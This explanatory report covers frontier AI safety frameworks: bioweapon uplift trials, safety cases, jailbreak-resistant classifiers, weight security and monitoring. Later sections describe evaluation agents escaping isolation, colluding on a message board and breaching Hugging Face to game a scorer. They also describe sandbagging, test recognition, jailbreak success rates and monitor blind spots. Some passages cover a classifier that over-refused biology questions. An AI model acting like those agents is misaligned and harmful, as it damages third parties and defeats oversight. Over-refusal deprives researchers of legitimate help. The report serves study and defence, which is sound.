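In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Anthropic had judged that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Every participant's plan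 still contained critical failures.

*Claude 4 You safety and alignment*, a post on LessWrong, points out that no model could have reached the upper line, because five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. A reply there concedes that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic's alternative upper line was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that meant a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible gain over the control group was 75 points.

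The groups were also too small to show whether the true uplift was above or below the lower line of 2.8. Anthropic reports the scores as 25% and 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. At the extremes of those ranges, the uplift could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

Planning an attack is also easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier, tested practical skill. Participants had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The five tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. All participants could use the internet, and about half could also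 use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most procedures, even when they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

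The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The researchers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also not expert AI users. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

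The cell-culture result also supports SecureBio's view, in the dispute over tacit knowledge, that beginners can pick up basic techniques quickly. More than half of the internet group kept cells alive through three rounds of growth without a teacher. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for that task.

Novices gained far more from AI on tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers 57 novices. Ten from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 with science or engineering backgrounds did longer coding tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater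 for digital analysis than for physical work. A developer that relied on computer-based tests alone would probably warn too early about threats that depend on laboratory work. This is safer than warning too late, but it makes the warning less informative.

Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published in February 2026. If capability doubles every four months, models would have become four times as capable in those eight months. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, it complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The most realistic tests therefore can't provide an early warning about the newest model, though they can help developers interpret quicker tests.

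Trials with experts test for the higher thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one in which 20 biologists with PhDs spent up to 20 hours designing novel biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without it, but the graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

In a second trial, experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 would be an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, which is above both thresholds, but a later model whose users averaged three failures would have triggered the warning under the old threshold and not under the new one.

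Successive models are hard to compare in this second trial. Users of Opus 4 averaged 8.4 critical failures in two days, users of Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 in three days, and users of Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 in four. The groups with more time had fewer critical failures, so the results can't separate the effect of a better model from that of extra time.

In a trial from November 2026, the developer of a new model called Beam tested whether it gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Beam's users scored lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence about marginal risk, but it doesn't show whether either model had crossed a threshold. Comparing a model with a rival can hide a steady rise in risk, as can comparing each model with its predecessor. Anthropic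 excluded other companies' models from its baseline in 2023 for this reason, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom".

### Acting when the tests can't rule out danger

When a developer's tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can make a precautionary designation, which means applying that threshold's safeguards without concluding that the model has crossed it. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy made this a rule, so the safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. The rule also gives developers earlier warning, because they usually become unable to rule out a threshold some time before their models reach it.

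Anthropic first used the rule for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The uplift of 2.53 was below the 2.8 line, but Anthropic considered it too close. The model scored 83% and 72% on the two virology tasks, where the line was 80%. Deloitte's testers found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the route to a weapon but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. When Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, he acknowledged that the company wasn't certain the model posed a severe risk.

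Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, stayed under the weaker ASL-2 protections. Its virology scores of 55% and 64% also fell in the range that called for more testing. Anthropic relied partly on Sonnet 4's lower uplift of 1.70, although the trial had used an earlier version that was probably less capable. The line between "can't rule out" and "can rule out" was therefore a matter of judgement. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an Epoch AI analysis, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4 and whether such tests could support it.

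OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the product as High in biology while admitting that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, notes that the product scored about the same on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. The scores alone therefore don't explain the change. ChatGPT Agent could browse, run code and use a visual browser together, which may have made it more useful to an attacker. OpenAI had also been trying out early versions of the safeguards on o3, so caution was more practical by July.

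In a social media post quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI soon applied the same reasoning to its main product, and the *GPT-5* system card repeats the precautionary wording almost unchanged.

In both of these cases the developer had safeguards ready to switch on, so it could be cautious without withholding the model. Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was a harder test of the rule. It already had ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed the next thresholds, for helping state weapons programmes and for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic concluded that it had crossed neither, but admitted that the biological conclusion was "less clear" than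 it would like and that the case for ruling out the research threshold was weaker than for any previous model.

Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 4.6's research ability mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. At first, two thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and three thought it probably could within three months, given better tools. Anthropic contacted these five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with this view. Each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the final count was zero out of 16. Anthropic describes no such follow-up with the 11 who had said no. People who build a model know its weaknesses well, but they also work for a company that wants to release it.

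Anthropic took precautions on automated research without designating the model as past the threshold. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the risk from misaligned goals was acceptable. The company published a report on sabotage risks to meet the second requirement. It could not take the same approach in biology, because the next threshold there required safeguards above ASL-3, which Anthropic had left largely undefined.

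Three cases are too few to establish that developers say "can't rule out" when their safeguards are ready and "can rule out" when they aren't. The evidence on Opus 4.6 also differed from the evidence on Opus 4. Expert users of Opus 4.6 averaged more than three times the number of critical failures set as the warning line, while the Opus 4 result in 2025 was close to its line. But developers do have an incentive to let the readiness of their safeguards influence the decision, and an outsider can't easily check a decision that depends on expert opinion and staff interviews.

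A precautionary designation also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and other companies to act. When it announced version 3.0, it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could show neither that risks were low nor that they were high, and acknowledged that its own uncertainty made a weak case for wider action. The ambiguity remained later in 2026, when Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it "treats" the model as having the capabilities for non-novel weapons.

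### How tests can miss a threshold

A test is saturated when models score so highly that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Experts averaged 22% on the virology test that Anthropic used for Opus 4. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten that score, and Opus 4.6 scored 48%. Opus 4.6 also exceeded the rule-out level on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tasks and solved nearly every problem in a standard set of hacking exercises. Anthropic could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress.

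Saturated tests have already warned a developer of possible danger, but they give no further information. A developer whose models have passed every quick test may not know whether they are one doubling from the threshold or five. Harder tests would help, but experts have to write them, and the tests may stay useful for only a few model generations. Anthropic now avoids making commitments far ahead, and says in version 3.4 of its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

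Weak elicitation is more dangerous because it makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, more time or different tools might bring out more. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on making a piece of code run faster, the model's best result was a 190-fold speed-up with the usual supporting software and 427-fold with an experimental version. Anthropic estimated that a person would need about eight hours to reach 200-fold and 40 hours to reach 300-fold. By that estimate, the experimental software raised the model's apparent ability from about eight hours of human work to more than 40, a factor of at least five. In the margin formula, with a four-month doubling time, an error of that size removes about nine months of warning.

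Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. ChatGPT Agent could browse the web during tests, so it may sometimes have found an answer instead of working it out, which would inflate its score. For an early-warning system, overstating capabilities is less serious than understating them, although repeated false alarms would make developers less willing to act on a real one.

The third problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, or underperform on purpose. More elicitation won't necessarily fix this, because the model may hold back however the testers prompt it. Anthropic expects that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Developers also rely on models to run the tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate Opus 4.6 itself, and to analyse the results. The company thought the risk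 was small because it had found no sign that the model had coherent misaligned goals, but acknowledged that staff might come to accept code they didn't fully understand.

A developer that can't trust low scores can't use them to rule out any threshold a model might plausibly have reached. Under the precautionary rule, it would then have to apply the stronger safeguards whatever the tests showed.

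## What makes safeguards sufficient

Premise 4 is that developers can build safeguards that lower the risk enough. The evidence for it is stronger for some dangers than for others. Misusing a developer's own service takes much more work now that classifiers guard it, though expert testers still get past them. Companies can plausibly protect their model weights from ordinary criminals, but neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind promises to protect them from a state that makes theft a priority. Developers are least sure how to protect against a model's own unauthorised actions.

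### Three standards for "enough"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no figure for "sufficiently". Astra was the first model for which OpenAI had to meet this standard during development as well as before release.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows why a figure would be hard to use. The blogger thezvi goes through its estimates for novel biological weapons in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon within a decade at 5% to 20%. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per actor. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the same figures give for ten actors.

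The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and thezvi thought even the top was too low. A safeguard could cut the real risk tenfold, and the new risk might still fall within that range. Developers therefore need another way to decide when their safeguards are sufficient, and they have tried three.

A developer can promise a fixed list of controls. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, largely defined its AI Safety Levels this way. Anyone with access can check whether each control is in place, but a developer can install them all and still be vulnerable to an attack it didn't foresee when it wrote the list.

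In October 2024 Anthropic replaced much of the detail in its ASL-3 requirements with outcomes that safeguards had to achieve. Protections had to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and model weights had to be highly protected against most attackers. This let engineers swap a weak tool for a better one without rewriting the policy. But such outcomes are hard to observe. If a company has seen no successful attack, its defences may be working, nobody may have tried, or it may have missed an attack that succeeded.

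The remaining option is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that releasing a system for a particular use would be acceptably safe. Many safety-critical industries already use them. The developer has to say which attackers it has considered, why each would fail, and what evidence supports each step of the argument, so that a reviewer can challenge individual steps.

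Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its policy that listing controls for future models proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover. For non-novel weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. For automated research, the argument has to cover users backed by the strongest states, malicious employees including the chief executive, and the models themselves.

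However, Anthropic has moved towards safety cases more in its recommendations for the whole industry, where these arguments appear, than in its own commitments. It separated those recommendations from its own plans in the same revision that withdrew its pledge to pause. Its plan for non-novel weapons is still mostly a list of controls, the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard as well, but won't guarantee that it can do so against attackers who keep adapting.

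### Whether a safety case can be convincing

Engineers developed safety cases for systems they understood far better than anyone understands a frontier model. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), written by a doctoral student in safety assurance, describes the usual method. The designer first draws a boundary between the system, which the designer controls, and its environment. The argument then covers a stated range of conditions and usually considers harm from intended use, not deliberate abuse.

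That last limit excludes most of what preparedness frameworks are meant to address. Unlike the wind a bridge has to withstand, a person trying to misuse a model looks for the weakest point in its safeguards and may try again every day with new tools, so evidence about past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

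Anthropic made one such argument in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the section that year with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and found significant problems with its analytical rigour.

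The review shows that a written argument gives outsiders something specific to reject, which a bare assurance does not. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. The rejection also had no automatic effect, since Anthropic's leaders have the final say and outside reviewers can only publish their disagreement.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In his view, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He adds that even a perfect test of whether a release was dangerous would not address the theft of an unreleased model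 or of the recipe for making it.

Westover prefers blunt rules, such as forbidding companies to use a model for AI research until it is six months old. Such a rule is attractive because it needs no risk assessment, but it applies whether or not a given model is dangerous. A safety case can address his objection about theft by covering security, as Anthropic's recommended arguments do. His doubt that anyone can write a convincing safety case is harder to answer, and METR's review supports it, at least for automated research.

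### What OpenAI asks for before training

Most safety cases concern the release of a finished model. After the Hugging Face breach, in which an unreleased model caused the damage, OpenAI proposed that a company should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal appears in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

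The financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines, describes what the document has to cover:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated agents check the training data and repair faulty tasks, so that the model isn't rewarded for cheating. They also track whether the model recognises that it is in a test and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** The company secures both the sandbox and the research systems that run it, tests them continually with simulated attacks, and keeps records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
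- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. Urgent alerts have a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges one in time, the affected training run stops automatically.

Someone outside the training team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The company should also have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if staff later find a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

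According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the leaders responsible for a training run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects. After a serious incident, OpenAI wants the company to investigate the cause experimentally and publish the findings.

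The automatic stop is probably the strongest of these measures, because it works even when people are busy or reluctant to decide. The vetoes are weaker than they sound, because everyone who holds one works for the company and the head of research has a stake in the run. OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects to change them, but they address a gap that others have also noticed. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British institute AISI, warns that capabilities have outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks arise during development.

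### The layers against misuse

Defences against misuse are more developed. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts current practice into work on the model, controls on access to it, and tests that inform release decisions. A request for dangerous help faces several layers of safeguards.

The first safeguard is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model on examples to decline harmful requests but still answer similar harmless ones. This costs almost nothing to run, but the same network has to both answer requests and detect harmful ones. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

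Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers using a "constitution", a plain-language description of which content to allow and which to block. A language model generated many examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. To change what the classifiers block, staff edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain.

Under tiered access, Anthropic lets some users use models without classifier restrictions on the answers. No classifier can distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker by the words of a request alone, but checks on a customer's identity and employer can help. These checks also make it harder for banned users to return.

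Rapid response means blocking new jailbreaks after some have got past the other safeguards. Alwin Peng and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024). Given one example of each type of jailbreak, their best method retrained a classifier, which cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of less similar attacks by a factor of about 15. The method only works once someone has found an example, so a developer needs good monitoring to use it.

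The layers can support each other. Suppose a person needs ten dangerous answers, each attempt has a 4.4% chance of getting past the classifier, and each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of getting one answer before a ban is 0.044 ÷ (0.044 + 0.956 × 0.1), or about 32%. The chance of getting all ten from one account is about 1 in 100,000. Without bans, the person would need about 230 attempts on average to get all ten.

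This calculation treats the attempts as independent. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most questions in a field, so whoever has one gets the tenth answer almost as easily as the first. Anthropic considers highly effective universal jailbreaks the most concerning attacks for this reason, and mostly looks for them when it tests robustness.

### How robust the classifiers are

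Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large test in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They invited outsiders to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions in as much detail as an unguarded one. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, no participant found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. On 10,000 artificial attacks, a revised version cut the success rate from 86% for the unguarded model to 4.4%. It refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the unguarded model and used 23.7% more computing power.

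In February 2025, Anthropic put a model with safeguards online for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions the safeguards were meant to block. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and four of them got answers to all eight, including one who found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a successor that uses less computing power. A light classifier, which relies partly on the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one that reads the question and answer together. This took about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the heavier classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

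Outside tests are less reassuring. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one, a fortyfold improvement. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and seven hours of expert work is far less than the thousands of hours in Anthropic's trials. The tests used different models and rules, though, and AISI's staff are professional specialists, unlike many bounty hunters. According to thezvi, the August 2026 Risk Report shows that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources are.

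Hours of human effort may soon be a poor measure of how strong a safeguard is. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated system for attacking the company's own biological classifiers. Anthropic tested it on eight questions and three generations of classifier, and compared its results with the best human entries in bounty programmes that ran from April to September 2026. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while people took weeks or months.

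A developer with such a system can find and fix weaknesses before release. An attacker with a similar system could search for them just as fast, though each attempt on a live service risks a ban. Anthropic still promises only to maintain the rigour of its protections and says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of premise 4. A casual user or an impatient criminal will probably fail against a well-guarded model, but a skilled group with weeks to spend might succeed, and such a group could do the most with the answers. Live monitoring offers some further protection, which matters because people do try to misuse models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers only misuse that the company detected between December 2025 and August 2026, and a news account carried by the radio station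 WDBO mentions attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons.

### Traffic that never reached the classifiers

All of these tests rely on requests passing through the safeguards, but the August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that a great many did not for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biology did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors hired through outside vendors use these platforms to talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

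An internal setting had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the company's monitors never saw this traffic. Many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a relatively unskilled attacker from getting hired.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from exercises in which people were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercise transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served good or bad ends. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

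That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how reliably Sonnet 5 recognises a worrying message among 133 million exchanges. More importantly, Anthropic concluded that there were now more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us". It also corrected its February report, which had not considered the feedback platforms, and raised its rating of the biological risk at that time from very low to low.

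In Long's terms, Anthropic had drawn the system boundary too small. Its February argument might have been right about every user of the public product, but it left out 50,000 people. Thousands of hours of jailbreak testing could not have revealed this, because the testers were attacking classifiers that the contractors didn't have to go through. thezvi suggests that if someone reported getting around the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had used a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak.

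A smaller incident on the same platforms supports the same conclusion. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, this access included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but needed an outside tip to discover it.

Anthropic chose to publish all this, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's controls are worse than other companies' or only better documented. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside review of these reports but had not done so for this one.

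### Security against theft

Developers usually describe security with a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines the scale's five levels by the strength of the attacker each should stop. The last column of the table shows where Google and Anthropic have called for each level.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Where developers call for it |
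|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Neither |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Google's baseline for its Critical misuse levels |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google in 2025, for models that speed up AI research |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber units | Google in 2025, for models that automate AI research; Anthropic's industry recommendation for novel weapons and automated research |
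| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Neither |

Google strengthened its misuse standard in April 2026 to what it calls Security Level 2+. The GovAI review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists the additions, including staff dedicated to insider threats, background checks, simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries, and a response team available at all hours. The reviewer calls this a commitment in one place but also notes that the framework's security levels are "recommended", so it isn't clear what obligations Google would have if it fell short.

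Anthropic has committed to ASL-3 security, which it defines by the attackers it should resist rather than by a RAND level. The standard does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company. In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single stolen copy posted online would also give many people access to an unguarded model.

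Anthropic thinks novel weapons and automated research would probably need security of roughly SL4. For novel weapons, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. For automated research, it has promised "moonshot" projects to explore much stronger security. By October 2026 it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security practices, and another prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. But after early discussions, it doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years.

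Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, months before its 1 July 2027 deadline for a broad improvement in security. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by the time the capability arrives, but if the capability comes first, Anthropic will be in the situation that premise 2 describes. Westover cites press reports from October 2026 that researchers from a cybersecurity start-up had got inside Anthropic, which suggests that some of the basic work was unfinished.

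### Safeguards against the model's own actions

Alignment training and monitoring are the main protections once a model acts on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do things that nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access after staff saw failures that no test before deployment had captured. It then built new tests from those failures, improved the training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

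Anthropic monitors its staff's AI use with other Claude models, which read a large share of the work that agents do. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers look at around 50 cases a week. thezvi reports that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the genuine problems. Missing that many would be tolerable if the misses were random, since a model that misbehaves often would eventually be caught. The misses would matter much more if a model could predict which of its actions the filter would dismiss.

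Monitoring also has to cover the right places. In one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. According to thezvi, the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that oversight through models' visible reasoning is weakening.

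In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. It still thought its arguments probably supported the lower rating, but recent incidents across the industry had made it less certain. Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents, wrote a critique of the draft, which Anthropic also published. The model called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and reported that senior staff had disagreed over the rating. It had a conflict of interest, which it acknowledged, but it made criticisms that Anthropic called fair. There is no agreed boundary between "very low" and "low", so readers can't tell how much the change means.

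### What safeguards cost

Safeguards also have to be practical enough for a company to keep running them. The compute needed for classifiers has fallen sharply since 2025, but monitoring agents still adds substantial overhead, about a fifth at OpenAI. Isolated networks would slow researchers down, and Anthropic has devoted much of its prototype work to measuring by how much.

The harm from refusing legitimate work is harder to measure. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million ordinary requests produce only 500 refusals, but the average doesn't show who is refused. A virologist may ask about little except viruses, which most people never ask about. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from a range of experts and retrained it.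 The new version blocks far fewer harmless requests and, in Anthropic's tests, still generally catches the dangerous ones.

The episode shows the value of having a strict safeguard ready, since Anthropic could release the model at once and relax the filter later. But in the meantime biologists lost a useful tool, and some of them may have been working on vaccines or detecting new diseases. A safeguard that obstructs such work also weakens the public defences that biosecurity partly depends on.

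### Once open-weight models catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without safeguards, as a thief could with stolen weights. If an open model matches today's best closed model in a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can wait and use the open model instead. On this view, expensive safeguards on one company's model mainly inconvenience its honest customers.

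The objection is strong for any fixed level of capability. Westover estimates that the United States leads China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, by several months. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months and better public defences take two years to build, safeguards on closed models cover only the first six months of those two years.

Those months are more useful for defence in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which The Next Web credits with finding 10,000 critical flaws in a month. If software makers repair those flaws before an equivalent open model appears, that model can't exploit them. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch, and a few months is little time to improve DNA screening or stockpile vaccines.

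The lag also depends partly on safeguards. Some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. The August Risk Report warns that a distilled model could inherit dangerous abilities without the original's protections. Westover thinks that much Chinese progress closely follows American work. A company that protects its weights, research and outputs may therefore lengthen the period in which its other safeguards matter. By the same reasoning, a company that advances capabilities shortens the time until a model without safeguards has them.

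Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models still did poorly on questions relevant to biological weapons after further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, but they could use such information when the prompt supplied it. The models were small, and the method depends on open-weight developers choosing to use it. It also suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a useful model, but the skills needed to attack software are largely the same as those needed to write and repair it.

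## The first model rated Critical: GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the company's predefined Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI delayed the model, added safeguards and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the time of the tests, the company already had most of its protections against misuse by customers, but it lacked many of those it needed against a model's own actions. It built these in a hurry after another of its models had broken into a different company.

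### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the full safeguards it uses in its products. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. Astra was not involved, and most of this was done by an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

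METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the investigators found the agents already had the answers to the exercises. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

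The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. California sued the company over the attack in November.

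OpenAI already had a safeguard that could have helped, but, as with Anthropic's contractor traffic, the company had not extended it to a dangerous activity. It used automated monitors to read the reasoning of models in many of its large training runs and in most of its staff's coding work, but not in these evaluations. When OpenAI later applied its newer monitoring system to the records, it found that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

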